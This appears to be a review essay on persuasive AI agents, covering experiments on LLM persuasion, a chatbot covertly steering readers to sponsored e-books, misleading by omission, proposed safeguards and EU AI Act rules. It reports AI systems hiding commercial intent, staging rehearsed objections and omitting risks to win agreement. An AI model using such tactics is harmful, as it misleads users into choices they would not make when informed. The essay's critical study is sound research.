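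Participants saw a video about the film they had rated lowest. Their ratings of it rose by 0.285 with one agent, 0.413 with two agents addressing them directly, and 0.604 when they watched one agent persuade the other. The differences were not statistically significant. Very low ratings tend to rise when people are asked again, and without a group that saw no recommendation, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to persuasion. The films were invented, so any persuasion did not depend on the quality of a real film.

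In a later experiment, participants took part in the conversation themselves. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people discuss healthy eating with an agent that tried to persuade them. For three quarters of them, a second agent called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Yuu began with doubts, and in some conversations it was scripted to announce at the third turn that it was convinced. In two versions, Yuu also chatted with the participant beforehand about everyday habits such as exercise or sleep.

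The table gives the differences implied by the published comparisons, measured on a five-point scale against a group that talked to the persuader alone.

| What Yuu did | Difference in attitude change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted first, then became convinced | +0.27 | No |
| Became convinced, without chatting first | −0.16 | No |
| Chatted first and never became convinced | −0.36 | Yes |

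Participants reported accepting the persuasion much more at the moment Yuu accepted it. By the end, however, a convinced Yuu had not moved them significantly further than the persuader alone. The clearest effect was that a Yuu that kept its doubts held people back. The attitude measure also asked participants how well they ate beforehand but how well they would like to eat afterwards, so some of the improvement in every group could reflect the difference between habits and wishes.

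*Multi-Perspective Persuasion by a Council of Virtual Coaches* (2020) tested the virtual coaches from the Council of Coaches project with 38 people, who heard three coaches give six tips on losing weight, once with short discussions between the coaches and once without. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in how people saw the coaches or their coaching, but in interviews people seemed slightly more committed to advice after the discussions. Each discussion lasted only 20 to 30 seconds, and the next coach to speak mostly commented on the previous tip before promoting another, so the experiment only weakly simulated experts changing one another's minds.

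### Language models against trained persuaders

The older chatbots used arguments that researchers had collected or written, whereas a language model can argue about almost anything. According to work on GPT-4 by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and others, cited by Sasaki and Inaba, language models with very little personal data about the listener can produce more persuasive arguments than people can. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a political persuasion experiment with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues. In it, further training and the instructions in the prompt mattered far more than model size, so a developer can make an agent more persuasive without building a larger model.

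Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent models with people who were highly motivated to persuade. Their four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about an unrelated topic.

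The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The "selected" participants were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. In every group except the ordinary participants, the best performers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | The models' lead, in points |
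|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected participants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All these leads were statistically significant. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For their coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

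The models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much they write. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to the debaters' message length and reply speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect.

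The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies about 4.6 per conversation. The restricted model made more than twice as many, in longer conversations, but was only as persuasive as the debaters. The debaters apparently persuaded people more with each claim, and seem to have lost to the unrestricted model because it could make so many.

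The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and counting only the accurate ones predicted the effect less well than counting them all. Participants could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A model can therefore persuade people without being inaccurate, but accuracy adds little to its persuasiveness.

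The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Donating is closer to adopting a goal than changing an opinion is, because the person gives something up, although here they gave up at most a pound they had just received.

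### An agent that steers a choice

In these experiments everybody could see which side the persuader was on, but people can't always see this when an agent helps them choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to pick an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Because these books were selected at random, they were on average no better for the reader than the others, so any preference for them came from the way the system presented them.

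| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in detecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, listed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, instructed to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

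Detection accuracy is the share of books a reader identified as promoted that were sponsored, and readers who noticed no promotion scored zero. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Hiding this intent made the chatbot less effective, but most of the readers it steered did not notice.

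This is the closest of the persuasion experiments to negotiating a goal, because the reader could choose among many options, the agent had an interest of its own, and the two talked about what the reader wanted. An automated health coach whose owner sells running shoes would be in much the same position.

After choosing, readers could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. In the three groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. Only 30% to 39% had kept it at first, so the drop amounts to roughly one in seven of them. Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest and say that readers largely stood by their choices. But the second decision offered only the same book or the dollar, so a reader who was content to keep a free thriller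 might still have chosen a different book if the chatbot had been neutral.

### Moved or misled

An agent persuades someone when what it says changes what they believe or decide. It misleads them if it does this by giving them a false picture, for example through an untrue claim, an omitted fact or a staged reaction like Yuu's. The operator who learns that someone really is knocking in the stairwell may change their mind completely without being misled. A patient may be misled but move only slightly, from walking to running, because the coach left out a risk to the knees. Most of these experiments report the size of the shift as their main result, and readers can't tell from it whether anyone was misled.

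The usual measure of persuasion also counts movement in one direction only. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each persuader a position and measured success by how far the participant moved towards it. In a negotiation over a goal, the operator's fact about the stairs should also change the robot's view. A robot that insisted on the stairwell and persuaded the operator to agree would score well by this measure, even though it sent the search to the wrong place.

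People negotiating a goal may be harder to move than people discussing policy, because they often know things the agent doesn't. A patient, for example, knows more about their own evenings than any coach does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the models' lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but only fell from 7.0 points to 5.4. An operator under time pressure might be easier to move, with no time to check the agent's claims. The effect would fade too late to help, because the robot would have finished the search within the hour. A patient's goal has to last for months, so the patient may agree to run every night and then stop when the coach's arguments no longer seem convincing.

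An experiment could tell good persuasion from bad by comparing what people choose after talking to the agent with what similar people choose when they know everything relevant. A hypothetical trial could randomly assign 300 patients to three groups of 100 and have them all choose an exercise goal from the same list.

| Group | Patients who choose the nightly run |
|---|---|
| No advice | 20 |
| A coach argues for the run | 60 |
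| A full account of every option, including the risks and the coach's interests | 30 |

The coach raised the number of patients who chose the run by 40, but full information raised it by only 10. So, on balance, the coach led about 30 patients to a goal they would not have chosen if they had known more. The same shift of 40 would have been a good result if 60 patients in the informed group had also chosen the run. Amgoud and Vesic's ideal solution is much the same standard for agreements between software agents.

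Mistakes could still cancel out in the group totals, for instance if the coach talked some patients with bad knees into running and put off others who would have enjoyed it. So the trial should also give the coached patients the full account afterwards and let them choose again from the whole list. Switching would show which patients had been misled, but some people stick to a choice once they have made it, so the trial also needs the separate informed group. The researchers would also have to check the coach's claims, since false claims could still lead patients to the right goal.

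Somebody has to decide what belongs in the full account, and this will be harder for an exercise plan than for a book. But the trial would use the choices that patients make for themselves when they are well informed, so it would not need a correct answer about what patients should want.

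## Limits on a persuasive agent: rules proposed and whether they were tested

Suppose a health coach proposes a run every evening, and the patient objects that running hurts their knee. The coach replies that a certain kind of shoe reduced runners' knee pain in a trial. The patient has no answer and adopts the goal. Both sides followed the rules of the dialogue and told the truth, but the coach knew and did not mention that the trial excluded people with an earlier knee injury, which this patient has had.

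As with the robot's faulty sensor, the goal remains in place only because the agent withheld a fact. A dialogue game can check that each move is legal, but legal moves don't guarantee that the better goal wins.

Modgil (2017) explains in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* that the winner of such games depends only on the public record, not on anything either party keeps to itself. Even then, the result is guaranteed to match the argumentation framework built from that record only if the parties make every legal argument the record allows.

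People often miss arguments they could make from what has already been said. A patient may mention that they work until eight, then fail to object when the coach proposes a run at seven. Software is much less likely to overlook such a conflict, so the party with more computing power has an advantage even when both have the same facts.

Thinking of more arguments is an advantage too. Suppose the coach has a 90% chance of answering any one objection, and the goal stands only if the coach answers them all. A patient who thinks of ten objections defeats the goal 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while one who thinks of three defeats it 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), even though the goal's merits are the same.

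### Argument as a safeguard

Modgil still thinks argument protects people, partly because of a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that human reasoning evolved for communication. Speakers give reasons so that others will believe them, and listeners examine those reasons to avoid being misled. Someone who reasons alone tends to collect support for what they already believe, but in a discussion other people raise objections. On this account, a patient who argues with a coach is safer than one who only receives its advice.

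Argument could also correct an agent's aims. An agent with a badly specified goal may do harm its operator never intended, and almost any goal gives it a reason to resist correction. Some researchers want agents to learn human values by observing people. Modgil objects that people don't always behave ethically and are often unsure what is right, especially with new technology. In one of Modgil's scenarios, an AI system told to maximise happiness steers people into increasingly virtual lives, supposedly for their own benefit. If it learned only from behaviour, it might take the hours they spent living this way as proof that it was right, so people would have to argue with it about what they wanted from their lives.

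Another reason not to restrain an agent too tightly is that its warnings only work if it can persuade people. An operator who ignored everything the robot said would have left someone knocking in the stairwell.

Modgil acknowledges that the benefits of reasoning together depend on a shared interest in the truth or the right decision. A coaching agent whose owner sells running shoes may not have that interest. Modgil also says people benefit from an agent's far better access to evidence, but the same access helps a self-interested agent win the argument. Listeners may not be vigilant enough to make up for this, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. Modgil's paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

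A restraint should therefore stop bad goals and let good ones through. If a coach proposes 70 good goals and 30 bad ones, and patients accept 80% of each, they adopt 56 good goals and 24 bad ones. A restraint that makes the coach half as persuasive, cutting acceptance of both kinds to 40%, leaves 28 good goals and 12 bad ones, so 30% of the adopted goals are still bad. A restraint that left 50 good goals and 6 bad ones would protect patients much better, even though the coach would remain more persuasive.

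### Rules about what the agent may say

The simplest limit is a right to refuse without giving a reason. Rahwan and colleagues allow a goal to be refused as a matter of taste. This right does not protect the patient who believed what the coach said about the shoes, because that patient no longer wants to refuse.

A persistent agent can also get around a refusal by proposing a slightly shorter run the next day. To be useful, a refusal would have to cover similar goals and last for some time, perhaps a month. The coaching game by Snaith and colleagues has no move for rejecting a goal. The patient can end the dialogue at any time, but the software is supposed to ensure that a coach always responds to the patient's last remark. This courtesy gives the coach one more chance to persuade a patient who is trying to leave.

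A ban on threats and promised rewards would stop an agent from creating new reasons just to win. In a dialogue game, the designer can leave those locutions out. A language model has no fixed list of locutions, so another program would have to recognise threats in ordinary text. It might miss a disguised threat, such as the warning about the 30-day streak. Banning rewards could also stop the agent from mentioning something useful, such as an insurer's discount for people who exercise. One solution would be to let the coach mention rewards already on offer before the conversation but not invent new ones.

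Neither rule would have revealed what the coach left out about the trial, but a duty to answer critical questions might have. Modgil suggests that a program could manage the dialogue and use such questions to prompt both sides, and cites a program that helps clinicians decide whether a patient should receive a particular organ. Its developers found the standard questions too general to guide people in writing arguments, so they needed specific ones about the safety of medical treatments. Likewise, asking whether the trial included people like this patient would have exposed the problem with the shoes, while a general question about whether running has side effects might not have.

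Critical questions reveal only the omissions that somebody anticipated. A duty to disclose counterarguments would also require the agent to volunteer what it knows against its own proposal. The agent could still comply by listing trivial drawbacks and omitting a serious one, and the patient would have no way to tell. If the agent had to keep its sources on file, an auditor could search them for facts against the goal and compare those facts with what the agent told the patient.

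Dialectical reconciliation, as proposed by Vasileiou and colleagues, aims for understanding instead of assent, which gives the agent one less reason to keep arguing after the person has understood. But a patient can understand a one-sided case and still be misled by it, and someone still has to adopt a goal. A designer could have the coach explain the options and then stay silent while the patient chooses.

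### Checks by another program

A second agent could have brought up the trial's exclusions. Snaith and colleagues let one coach challenge another. They argue that changing sides in this way might be a weakness in other negotiations but is a strength in goal-setting, because it shows a willingness to find the best outcome for the patient. The challenge is less useful if both coaches have the same gaps in their knowledge.

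An objection from one coach to another can mislead the patient if the coaches plan it together. Snaith and colleagues intended to add conversations where the coaches develop a joint strategy before the patient arrives. A rehearsed objection and answer could make a goal look as if it had survived real criticism. A challenger built on a different model, by a company with nothing to gain from the goal, would be more convincing.

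Another approach, used in ArgLLM-App, is to have separate software, called a solver, judge the arguments that a language model writes. The solver uses only the connections between arguments and any scores attached to them, so eloquence doesn't affect its result. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* that each argument also include a reference to the text it came from, so that people can check it.

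*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents a system called ArgEval and applies it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines, lists the possible treatments, and writes general arguments for and against each one. Each argument has a condition that determines whether it applies to a patient. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a brain area responsible for functions such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, the system removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, then calculates the strength of the rest.

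This could have prevented the mistake about the shoes. If the argument had included the condition "no earlier knee injury", the system would have dropped the argument for this patient. Users can also correct a general argument, and the correction applies to every later patient who meets its condition. This works well for medical errors, but one patient's dislike of running shouldn't affect anybody else's recommendation.

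The language model still chooses and scores the arguments, and it makes mistakes. In the published example, it listed one chemotherapy drug as a separate treatment when the drug belonged under a broader category, although this did no harm. The solver also cannot detect whether two arguments make the same point.

ArgEval uses the same DF-QuAD formula as ArgLLM-App. Suppose the claim that a patient should run has a base score of 0.5, with one supporting argument scored 0.5 and one opposing argument scored 0.7. The claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, so the system advises against running. If the model writes the supporting argument in three different ways, each scored 0.5, the combined support rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The claim's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.59, and the system recommends running. To prevent this, another program would have to merge the duplicates, which it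 could do only by reading their wording.

A designer could also limit what the agent models about the person. The coach might be allowed to consider a bad knee but not a fear of disappointing the doctor, which would stop it from choosing an argument because it works on an anxious patient. The line is hard to draw because a coach that knows a patient is lonely could suggest a walking group or make itself the patient's main source of company. A language model can also pick up on a patient's fears or loneliness during a conversation without storing a profile, so a rule about stored data would not cover this.

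### What tests with people show

The table gives the closest evidence from people for each restraint. It also includes the limit that Hackenburg and colleagues placed on the length and speed of a model's messages.

| Restraint | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Refusing without a reason | Everyone who played the treasure hunt with the arguing robot could overrule it with one click, so the experiment could not measure the effect of this right |
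| No threats or rewards | None in the formal work on threats and rewards; the rule exists there only on paper |
| Answering critical questions and disclosing counterarguments | Modgil reports a program for clinicians, but no trial of either duty |
| Understanding instead of assent | A test with 97 people measured what they learned and how satisfied they were, but not whether they could resist a bad decision |
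| A second agent | In an experiment with 480 people, a fellow listener that kept its doubts made the persuader less effective |
| A separate solver | Dejl and colleagues tested treatment recommendations, not whether the system protects users from persuasion |
| Limits on modelling the person | With 245 people, a chatbot that planned around their concerns was barely more persuasive than one that chose arguments at random |
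| Shorter and slower messages | A language model lost its lead over coached debaters |

The evidence that a rule reduces an agent's advantage is strongest for the limit on messages, although the experiment was not designed to test whether people made better choices. Since that advantage came largely from the number of claims, a rule against profiling alone would probably leave most of it in place.

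The drop in persuasion with the doubting listener is not enough to show that it helps people, because much of the advice they resisted was presumably good for them. The experiment did not test whether such an agent would also protect people from bad advice.

Disclosure raises the same problem. *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, 2016) cites earlier research in which making people aware of a persuasive strategy's aims and effects made it less likely to work. That is a drawback for a company selling shoes, but whether it is one for a patient depends on which goals the patient stops accepting.

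A solver might also fail because people trust it too much. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* lists this over-reliance as an open problem. Its other open questions include whether people and agents decide better together than separately, how easily people find and correct mistakes, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work alone.

### What people find acceptable

Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014), in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, asked which methods of persuasion a machine may use. They adapted the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people. Either a stationmaster or an automated surveillance system urges a bystander over an intercom to save them by an act that will kill someone else. The speaker uses an ordinary argument, a lie, or an appeal to positive or negative emotions.

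Stock and colleagues report the results from 124 Italian students and then a second study with 237 people in the United States. The students' answers were:

| Method | Share who found it morally acceptable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary argument | 57% |
| Lie | 55% |
| Appeal to positive emotions | 37% |
| Appeal to negative emotions | 24% |

Whether the speaker was a person or a machine made no detectable difference. Yet in the second study, 81% of participants said that persuasion by machines was morally unacceptable in general. This attitude did not predict how they judged particular messages, so answers to the general question alone are a poor guide to which methods people would tolerate.

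The tolerance for lies is surprising. Stock and colleagues suggest that a persuader who lies takes on responsibility for what the listener does. The emergency may also matter, since there are only seconds to save several lives. Participants were judging a message to somebody else, and a patient who found out that a coach had lied about their knee might be much less forgiving. These figures therefore only weakly support letting a health coach lie.

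Stock and colleagues want persuasive systems to adapt to each listener's moral views. In the second study, 33% of people saw no moral value in persuasion by machines, 38% were neutral and relatively accepting of lies, and 29% were positive and preferred ordinary arguments. A system could use a profile of a person's views to avoid methods that person objects to, but taken literally, this approach would also let it lie to the people who seemed to mind lies least.

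They also cite an older rule that designers should never persuade anyone of something the designers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. A designer who loves running could follow this rule and still build a coach that urges everyone to run every night. *Persuasion for Good* (2019), about a system that asks people to donate to a children's charity, also starts from the designer's good intentions. But it adds that people should know they are talking to a persuasive system and should be able to contact the human team behind it. A human adviser might have known about the exclusions in the shoe trial, but the patient would first have needed a reason to ask.

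### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the ban with the help of the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. It applies only if all of these conditions are met:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
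- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The company need not have intended to manipulate anyone. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the person is.

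A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social and economic situation, again only if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Fear of disappointing the doctor is not one of the listed weaknesses, but the general ban on manipulation can cover others.

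Ordinary persuasion remains legal. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines allow a system to appeal to "reason and emotions" if it explains its objectives and how it works. A coach owned by a shoe company would therefore face less legal risk if it told patients who owns it.

The ban may or may not cover the coach that left out the trial's exclusions. The omission could count as deceptive, and the patient would have decided differently with the full facts. But a few days of soreness would probably not count as significant harm, though lasting damage to the knee might. The ban would almost certainly not cover the chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored books, because an unwanted e-book does little harm. Other laws may still apply, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through interface design.

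A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 amended the EU's AI Act, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The prohibitions it added have applied since 2 December. They cover sexual and intimate content made without consent and child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), so they do not limit how an agent may argue.

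Further rules on manipulative design may follow. In November, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported plans for a list of banned practices. Design traps are usually interface features, such as a hard-to-find cancel button, so the list might not cover an agent that misleads people by what it leaves out of an argument.
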